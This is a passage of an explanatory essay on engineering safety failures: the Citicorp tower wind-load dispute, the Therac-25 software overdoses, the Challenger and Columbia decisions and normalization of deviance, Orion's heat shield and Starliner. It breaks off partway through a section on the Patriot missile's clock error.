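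Duthinh later obtained the results of the original tests. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* (2020), he suggests that LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two steady face winds that reach full strength together. This assumption doubles the calculated force in some braces, but real winds fluctuate and the two peaks rarely coincide. Computers of the 1970s could not calculate the force in every brace at every instant, so engineers had to combine averages and typical fluctuations. Duthinh's explanation is a reconstruction, and he finds it surprising that the error survived a consultation with Davenport, who had developed methods for handling such randomness.

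The NIST analysis also has limits. The Tokyo model had a flat top and stood alone in open terrain, whereas Citicorp's tower has a sloping roof and stands among other skyscrapers. The original tests included the surrounding buildings, and LeMessurier said in a 1995 lecture that face winds produced the larger overturning moments in those tests too. That answers part of the objection, but his worry was about individual braces, not the tower as a whole. Park and colleagues lacked a complete set of blueprints and had to choose the sizes of the steel members themselves.

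More importantly, the NIST researchers compared wind directions and did not check the bolts. Their calculation adds the building's weight to the wind force, which is the right way to test whether a brace would be crushed, but LeMessurier feared that the joints would be pulled apart. If corner winds load the braces less, they should also pull less on the joints. But the tower would still be safe only if its joints could withstand face winds, and by the specification for columns each joint needed about seven or eight bolts and had four. The repairs could therefore have corrected a real weakness even if NIST is right about the wind.

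Duthinh also cites a current US standard under which designers apply face loads on two sides together, each at 75% of its usual strength. In a brace that takes equal force from both, the total is 50% more than a single face load would produce, slightly above the increase that alarmed LeMessurier. The standard is a simplified rule and not much of a guide to how this tower behaves, but it gives little reason to think his concern was unreasonable.

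No detailed reply to NIST seems to have appeared in print. The American Society of Civil Engineers published the 2019 paper in its own journal, yet its review of Greenburg's book, ASCE (2025), presents the danger as real and does not mention the dispute. *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (Marani, 2025) does the same.

If LeMessurier was right, reviewers missed a flaw they could have seen, since a student found the higher stresses using documents from LeMessurier's own firm, although hindsight bias may make the flaw look more obvious than it was. If NIST is right about corner winds, Hartley and LeMessurier warned about a load that the design already covered, and a leading wind laboratory supported their warning. Repairs costing between $4 million and $8 million were still a sensible response, because LeMessurier believed in 1978 that thousands of lives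 were at stake.

The tower's survival does not settle the dispute. It stood for about a year before the repairs, and a building with a one-in-sixteen chance of collapsing each year would usually survive that long. The new plates then removed the disputed weakness. A calculation of the bolted joints as built, using the original wind measurements, could resolve much of the disagreement, but nobody appears to have published one.

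## Therac-25: a safety analysis that left out software errors

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis of the machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, but could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

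### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 treated tumours with accelerated electrons. For shallow tumours, it sent the electrons into the patient, and magnets swept the narrow beam across an area large enough to be safe. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that converted them into X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener absorbed most of the beam, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

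A turntable carried the equipment for both the electron and X-ray modes. In a third position, it held a mirror that staff used with a lamp to aim the machine while the beam was off. If the machine produced the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron or mirror position, a concentrated beam would reach the patient with no target or flattener in the way.

AECL had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were versions of older machines that could run without a computer, and both kept the older machines' hardware interlocks, the circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of these safety functions. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, one programmer wrote the software in assembly language over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. AECL produced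 very little documentation and mostly tested the complete machine. A manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### The 1983 fault tree

AECL's first safety analysis was a fault tree. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, lists its three assumptions about software. The first was that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained. The second was that programs do not wear out, which is true but irrelevant to errors present from the start. The third was that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as alpha particles.

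The fault tree did have boxes for the computer. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. Leveson does not give a unit. If these were hourly rates, the eleven machines AECL installed, running day and night, would together have selected the wrong energy about once in a million years and the wrong mode about once in 2,600 years.

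Even good data on broken components could not have supported these numbers. Components fail at random, so an engineer can estimate their failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the hours of operation. A programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the same inputs arrive with the same timing, so how often it occurs depends on how often operators enter those inputs with that timing. AECL could not estimate this frequency without knowing which inputs were dangerous. In the accidents that investigators could later explain, the computer had executed its program exactly as written.

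### Six overdoses

A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads. The dose estimates below are uncertain because hospitals that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital that the suspected malfunction was impossible |
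| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | Blamed a switch on the turntable |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer and scarring | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Suggested an electrical problem |
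| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Reproduced the fault once the hospital had explained how |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications; already terminally ill | Found a second software fault |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position, changed the design to tolerate a faulty switch, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. But AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

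When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's physicist did not believe the machine was responsible, because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the Hamilton accident.

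### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The fault behind the Tyler accidents was a race condition, an error that makes the result depend on the order in which processes running at the same time reach certain steps. The Therac-25's routines passed information through shared variables without reliable synchronization.

In March 1986 the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, though the prescription was for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen told her that the beam was ready. The software had meanwhile done the following:

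1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard routine marked data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine read the mode, which was still X-ray, loaded the beam settings for it and began to set the bending magnets. This took about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine, which ran once for each magnet, was supposed to watch for edits. But it did so only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore ignored any edit made while the later magnets were being set.
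4. The operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. Another routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found data entry still marked as complete, and moved on with the X-ray settings.

The beam came on at the X-ray current with the turntable set for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two. The radiation overwhelmed the chamber that measured the dose, so the screen showed 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The screen also showed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, the less serious kind of stop. She had seen many harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

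*Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the poor interface and the obscure message among the causes. Leveson and Turner treat the interface as a side issue. A clearer message might have prevented the second dose at Tyler, but the first came before any message appeared.

AECL's description of the fault leaves some questions open, but the operator's speed clearly mattered. The software could apparently detect an edit still under way when the magnets were ready, but it missed one that began and ended within the eight seconds they took to set. Operators became faster with practice. AECL had also let them copy values with the return key after they complained that data entry was slow. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

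After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. He had to practice before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to work quickly. A careful tester new to the screen would therefore probably have missed the fault, and the risk grew as operators gained skill, even though the machine had not changed.

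### A counter that returned to zero

In January 1987 an operator at Yakima turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. While the machine waited for this command, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

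Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Its value therefore went

253, 254, 255, 0, 1, …

and on every 256th pass the software skipped the check. The operator gave the command at just that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path.

The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran each time, the check lapsed for about a tenth of a second in every 26 seconds. A tester who pressed the button at a random moment would then have had at most about one chance in 256 of exposing the fault. The chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 attempts would have been at least

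(255/256)^100 ≈ 0.68

AECL fixed the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident, in which case AECL's redesign of the switches had not fixed the cause. Leveson and Turner say there is no way to confirm this, or to identify the faults behind the Marietta accident and the first Yakima accident.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

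After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, investigated the centre's Therac-20. Its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, and then the problem could disappear for months. Borger found that the students edited the treatment screen in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same software fault as at Tyler. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

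The Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20, though AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know this. The older machine had injured nobody, but its code had run with interlocks in place, so its record showed little about how safe the code would be without them. The Therac-20's blown fuses were evidence of a fault, but they looked like electrical trouble.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) uses the Therac-25 and the reused flight software of the Ariane 5 rocket to examine claims that long use proves software safe. Both Therac-25 faults were there from the start, but their triggers were so rare that the failures would have seemed random to an outsider. Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. The software was very reliable, working tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this to mean that it was safe.

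### The later analyses

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that AECL's letter did not describe the hazard, and demanded a full correction plan. AECL was still revising that plan when the second Yakima accident happened. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the planned changes, not yet installed, would have prevented that accident too.

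The plan eventually included a new safety analysis, finished in 1988, which did cover software. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* explains that the FMEA treated any combination of software faults as a single event, without examining how or why it might happen. The analysts assumed that if software caused a failure, no other part of the software would limit the damage. This cautious approach showed where the machine needed protection that didn't depend on software. But a single entry for software failure could not have led anyone to the eight-second window or to Class3.

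The new fault trees gave every software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's past performance. If the 1983 figures were also hourly, the estimated rate for selecting the wrong energy was now ten million times higher. The new figure at least reflected some experience, but Leveson and Turner compare using it for every software event to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate.

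An outside consultant also inspected the code for the most dangerous functions and found no path to a wrong result in the code that controlled scanning and energy selection. But the code was complex and time was short, so the inspection provided little confidence. AECL sensibly added hardware interlocks for both functions anyway.

### What reviewers could have found

A review on paper probably would not have uncovered the Tyler fault. There was little documentation to review, and the fault involved several routines and an operator's typing speed. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depends on an operator acting within a very narrow time window. Leveson thinks standard testing and verification would most likely have missed both known faults.

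The counter fault was much easier to find by reading the code. A programmer who saw that each pass added 1 to a one-byte variable, and asked what came after 255, would have found it without needing lucky timing. The unsynchronized shared variables were also a visible sign that race conditions were possible, even if nobody could have predicted this particular one.

AECL's analysts could have seen that the design was dangerous without finding either fault, by asking what would stop the beam if the software was wrong. The software had nearly full responsibility for safety, but the 1983 analysis assumed that the software contained no mistakes, so it did not examine that question.

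In 1985, before anyone knew of either fault, two outside reviewers asked for a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. One was a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic. The other was Canada's radiation regulator, which also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL did not install the device at the time, and it still let operators resume treatment after a pause, though it cut the limit from five times to three. An injury had prompted both reviewers' requests, so they had some hindsight, but interlocks of this kind were traditional on such machines.

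The device could have prevented the second Yakima accident, when the turntable was in the wrong place. It would not necessarily have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had requested but the beam settings were wrong. AECL's final 1987 plan covered both cases. It included hardware checks on the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Miller could not rule out further software faults, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

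Even with more formal verification, reviewers would still have needed to ask what operators might do. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) built a simplified mathematical model of the Therac-25. The model passes a standard check on the assumption that the operator chooses a mode, confirms it and fires, without going back to correct a typing mistake. It fails if the operator goes back and switches from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of the change at Tyler. A model of the Therac-20, with its interlocks, remains safe.

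Someone still has to think of the departures from the expected sequence. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, had language models propose them, then used a conventional program to test which ones the machine could tolerate. For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 proposed nine departures, six of which the researchers judged physically feasible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 21, eight of them feasible. The analysis of GPT-5.2's list found that re-selecting the mode was unsafe. This is a weak test of whether language models can predict such problems, because the models had probably encountered descriptions of the accidents in training and the researchers took their model of the machine from the earlier study.

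### Leveson's view thirty years later

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports limited progress. Computers now routinely keep the kind of logs that the Therac-25 had too little memory to store, though engineers often collect more data than they can interpret. Engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software and assume that code with a good record in one system will be safe in another. Leveson also considers the FDA's regulation of medical software weak, despite its impressive response once it understood the Therac-25 accidents.

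She is especially critical of numerical risk assessments. In every software accident she has investigated or read about, she writes, an assessment had helped convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. But this evidence comes only from accidents, so it leaves out assessments that were right. She offers the US Navy's submarine safety programme as an alternative, because it accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow probabilities of future events. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from excluding probabilities.

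Leveson also considers the Therac-25 unusual because its code contained mistakes. She argues that in almost all software accidents, the program met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, as with the Mars Polar Lander. She therefore criticizes safety standards that focus on whether code meets its requirements. She would also keep specific techniques such as FMEA out of standards, because a technique can become outdated long before anyone revises the standard.

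## Challenger and Columbia: reviewed anomalies that became acceptable

AECL's analysts never examined the software faults that injured patients, but NASA's engineers found damage on the space shuttle after flight after flight and reported it to reviewers, who approved the next launch. The engineers reported scorched rubber seals before the Challenger accident in 1986 and damage from falling insulation before the Columbia accident in 2003, each of which killed seven astronauts.

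### The joint and its O-rings

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Crews at the launch site stacked each booster from four segments, which made three "field joints" per booster. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. When the fuel ignited, the rising pressure was meant to push on a layer of putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary ring tightly into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

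Thiokol had predicted from its analysis that pressure would close the joint. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened by up to 1.3 mm. An opening joint could leave the secondary O-ring no longer pressed against the metal, but Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble. At Marshall, the engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Over the next fifteen months he drafted two more memos of protest, and the commission found no reply to either.

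In 1980 NASA listed the joint as having a backup, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. Marshall dropped the claim in December 1982 and reclassified the joint as a single-point failure. NASA's rules did not allow a single-point failure there, so officials signed a waiver. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the backup to work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly.

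### How erosion passed the reviews

Before each launch, managers held flight readiness reviews at successively higher levels, from Thiokol through Marshall to NASA headquarters. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea, so the reviewers had physical evidence of how the seals had performed on earlier flights.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why reviewers accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had burned 1.3 mm into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the next review |
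| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint | Erosion could reach 2.3 mm at most, and a ring missing 2.4 mm had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle joint's primary ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed; its secondary ring was also eroded | A weak leak test had missed a bad ring, and a stronger test would catch the next one |

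The 1984 decision rested partly on engineering analysis. Thiokol believed that holes in the putty let thin jets of gas strike the ring, and it based its limit of 2.3 mm on a calculation of what such a jet could do. But the margin between the calculation and the test was only about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the ring had already sealed. On 51-C, gas got past rings that had not sealed. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Headquarters received a single page, condensed from an 18-page analysis, that did not mention temperature.

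After 51-B, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which should stop flights until engineers solve the problem or show that it will not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. Both organisations also knew that the stronger leak test blew more holes in the putty. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in test pressure, and to 88% after the second.

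In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a fix. When the Rogers Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, why he would close it then, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Challenger's readiness review on 15 January did not mention the O-rings. When forecasters later predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for launch morning, Thiokol's engineers asked for a teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center.

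Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In bench tests the previous year, a squeezed ring had kept contact with metal plates as they separated at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In the booster, the secondary ring was a dependable backup only for about the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. If the cold delayed the primary ring's sealing beyond that, both rings could fail.

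Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the temperature on 51-C. Someone on the call objected that soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on 51-C was blacker and extended further round the joint, but he could not quantify the danger. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

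Thiokol's 53°F limit was open to criticism because it was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and the company had test-fired motors on the ground with joints as cold as 40°F. Marshall's position was weaker still. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought that reading absurd, because such a mass of propellant would stay warm through a night that froze the joints. They disagreed about which operating conditions the approval covered, and on Mulloy's reading it set no lower temperature limit for the seals.

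Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening it had tried to prove that they were not, and could not. No engineer could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the six joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

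When the call resumed, Marshall's shuttle manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Rogers Commission found that no one had thought to invite safety staff. Marshall's managers did not mention the call to the higher officials who gave the final approval. The lowest field joint of the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. A U.S. House committee reported that this joint had probably been at only 16°F, partly because a metal strut had drawn heat from it towards the liquid hydrogen tank.

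### The flights without damage

The comparison between the flights at 53°F and 75°F made temperature look irrelevant. All seven flights with damaged field joints give the same impression, because their joint temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are there too:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
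| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

These are the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004

or about one in 250. This overstates the evidence a little, because anyone doing the sum has already seen where to draw the line.

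The statistician Jeffrey Simonoff fits a standard model to the same data in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999). If *p* is the probability of damage to a given primary ring and *T* is the temperature in °F, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

The formula gives a 0.14 probability that a ring is damaged at 60°F and 0.82 at 31°F, the joint temperature usually assumed for Challenger. About one ring in six would be damaged at 60°F, and about five in six at 31°F.

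A damaged ring can still seal, so the risk to the crew was lower. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) breaks it into steps. At 31°F, the chance that gas would erode a primary ring was about 0.95. Gas had got past 7 of the 24 eroded primary rings, including those in nozzle joints, and in 2 of those 7 cases it had damaged the secondary ring as well. If *q* is the chance that a damaged secondary ring then fails, the risk for each joint is

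0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × *q* ≈ 0.079*q*

No secondary ring had ever failed, so *q* had to be estimated by judgment. Boisjoly had written in 1985 that if a field joint's primary ring never sealed, the outcome would be a "jump ball". The chance that at least one of the six joints fails is 22% if *q* is 0.5 and 11% if it is 0.25. The temperature was also 22 degrees below any in the data, and the chance of erosion could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

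Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the best-known analysis in 1989. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for a day at 60°F. Waiting would have removed most of the risk, though a 2% chance of losing the crew is still very high. The estimate also implies that Challenger could well have survived, and reviewers could then have cited a successful flight at 31°F when engineers next raised concerns about the cold.

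### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan built her account of the accident around this kind of reasoning. Normalization of deviance, her term, is the process by which people come to accept a departure from the design's expectations because earlier departures did no visible harm. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she describes a cycle of five steps:

1. Engineers see a sign of possible danger, such as a burned ring.
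2. The organisation officially acknowledges it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The organisation officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

Each review then judged new damage against the damage the previous review had accepted. The original standard was no O-ring erosion. By 1984 reviewers were accepting erosion of up to 2.3 mm, and by 1985 they were accepting gas leaking past the primary O-ring. No single step was very large, and few people compared the latest standard with the original.

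One rival explanation is that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The Rogers Commission came fairly close to this. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, it concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan describes how her own misreadings of the documents led her to a different view. The waivers, for example, looked like rule-breaking to outsiders but were a normal NASA procedure. She concluded, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, that nobody broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk.

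The claim that Marshall's managers were not reckless is easier to defend than the claim that they followed the rules. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which suggests he was not reckless. But NASA's rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not done so.

Schedule pressure is another possible explanation, and Boisjoly believed that Thiokol's managers were under a lot of it. Vaughan accepts that pressure mattered, but in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* she describes its influence as subtle, filtering down through the organisation. The events of that week fit her account. NASA had called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, so managers would accept a delay when a rule required one, but there was no rule about cold joints.

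Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts in *Visual Explanations* (1997). A plot of all the flights might well have changed the launch decision, but it would have been hard to produce that afternoon because even the 53°F figure for 51-C had required a special calculation. It is harder to explain why nobody made the plot during the year after 51-C, when Thiokol had already identified cold as a problem. Vaughan's account helps explain this, since people rarely look for a pattern in damage they have officially accepted.

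### Foam strikes on Columbia

The shuttle's specifications also ruled out debris from the external fuel tank hitting the spacecraft. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that insulating foam had come off the tank on the first flight and on most later flights that had usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents between missions, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters. Managers let the next shuttle fly before anyone had fixed the cause.

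On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. As in 1986, the engineers had to show that something was wrong, and they needed the pictures to do it. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February and destroyed the shuttle. A few days later the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and discounted the foam strike as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan writes that someone in his job could have said the same about O-ring erosion before Challenger.

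The board agreed with Vaughan, but this is not independent support for her theory, because she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report. The physical evidence doesn't depend on her. In a test that NASA could have done years earlier, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

### Telling learning from drift

An organisation that refused to accept any anomaly would never fly, and sometimes the original expectation is too strict. It matters whether reviewers accepted an anomaly because they had a new explanation of it or only because earlier flights had survived.

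Past successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A chart in NASA's records lists 171 field joints, six of them with eroded primary rings, and every primary ring had sealed. With no failures in 171 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/171, or 1.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With six joints on each shuttle, that upper limit would mean about a 10% chance of a failed seal per flight.

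The O-ring reviews relied on Thiokol's theory of gas jets as well as on the survival of earlier flights. Such a theory is useful only if it predicts what inspectors will find next and reviewers withdraw their approval when it turns out wrong. Thiokol's theory allowed for up to 2.3 mm of erosion, but a nozzle ring on flight 51-B came back with 4.3 mm. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this also cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. He replied that the limit did not apply to the nozzle ring because it had never sealed. That was true, but nobody had shown that a field-joint ring would always seal.

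### Orion's heat shield

NASA faced two similar decisions after its Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission in 2022. The capsule's heat shield lost chunks of charred material that should have stayed on. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, also reported unexpected melting in the bolts that joined the capsule to its service module. Engineers modified the bolts and considered either redesigning the shield or changing the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

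Investigators first looked for the cause of the char loss on Orion's heat shield, and National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* describes what they concluded. Avcoat, the shield's material, gives off gas as it heats. Orion had made a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere, rising and dipping again, and gas built up inside the Avcoat until it cracked. The more permeable parts of the shield, where gas could escape, had not lost char in the same way. This was good evidence that trapped gas was the cause, because both kinds of material had been through the same re-entry.

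NASA kept the existing heat shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, but changed the re-entry path. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* reports that the planned re-entry distance fell from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700. Critics, including the former astronaut and heat-shield researcher Charles Camarda, thought NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to risk a crew. Their concern was reasonable, because NASA meant the new path to reduce the cracking but left the less permeable material in place.

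The capsule splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Its commander, Reid Wiseman, saw a little char loss at the shield's edge, which NASA (2026) described as minimal in its first assessment. In September, *Raumfahrt* (2026) published a report that the shield had performed very well. A safe landing alone would prove little, as the shuttle's record shows. But NASA had predicted from its explanation that the new path would cause much less damage, and inspectors confirmed that it did.

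### Starliner

Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed during an uncrewed test flight in 2022. Before the first crewed launch in June 2024, engineers found a small helium leak and judged that the capsule could tolerate it. The case for flying was that Starliner had spare thrusters and plenty of helium. As it approached the International Space Station, more leaks appeared and five thrusters failed. According to Particle News' *NASA Labels Boeing Starliner Test a Type A Mishap*, later ground tests indicated that overheated Teflon seals had blocked the flow of propellant.

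NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe. NASA could not rule out further failures, so it sent the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. This time the people who wanted to fly had to prove that it was safe. Starliner landed safely, but that doesn't mean NASA was wrong, just as a successful launch at 31°F would not have meant that Boisjoly was wrong.

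A NASA investigation published in February 2026 was much more critical of the decisions before the flight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. He called the failures in NASA's leadership and decision-making the "most troubling" (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*). He blamed the delay in declaring a mishap on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme (ClickOrlando, 2026). He also said that engineers must understand and fix the problems before Starliner carries anyone again. The technical causes were still under investigation when the report came out (Smithsonian Magazine), so NASA had launched two people without a full explanation of why the thrusters failed.

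## Patriot and Ariane 5: use outside the conditions a design assumed

Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. A Patriot missile battery in 1991 and the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 also ran under conditions their designers had not planned for, and in both cases the software mishandled a number. Somebody in each organisation already had the information that would have exposed the problem.

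### A clock that lost a third of a second

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit covering that area, did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

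When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. It then processes signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile. The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time of the last radar detection.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, but the computer's registers held only 24. Cutting off the rest made the stored value too small by about one part in a million, or 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. After 100 hours the count had reached 3,600,000, so the error was

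3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the gate. The last column extends a measurement by Israeli crews, who found a shift of 20% after eight hours:

| Hours running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the gate in metres | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
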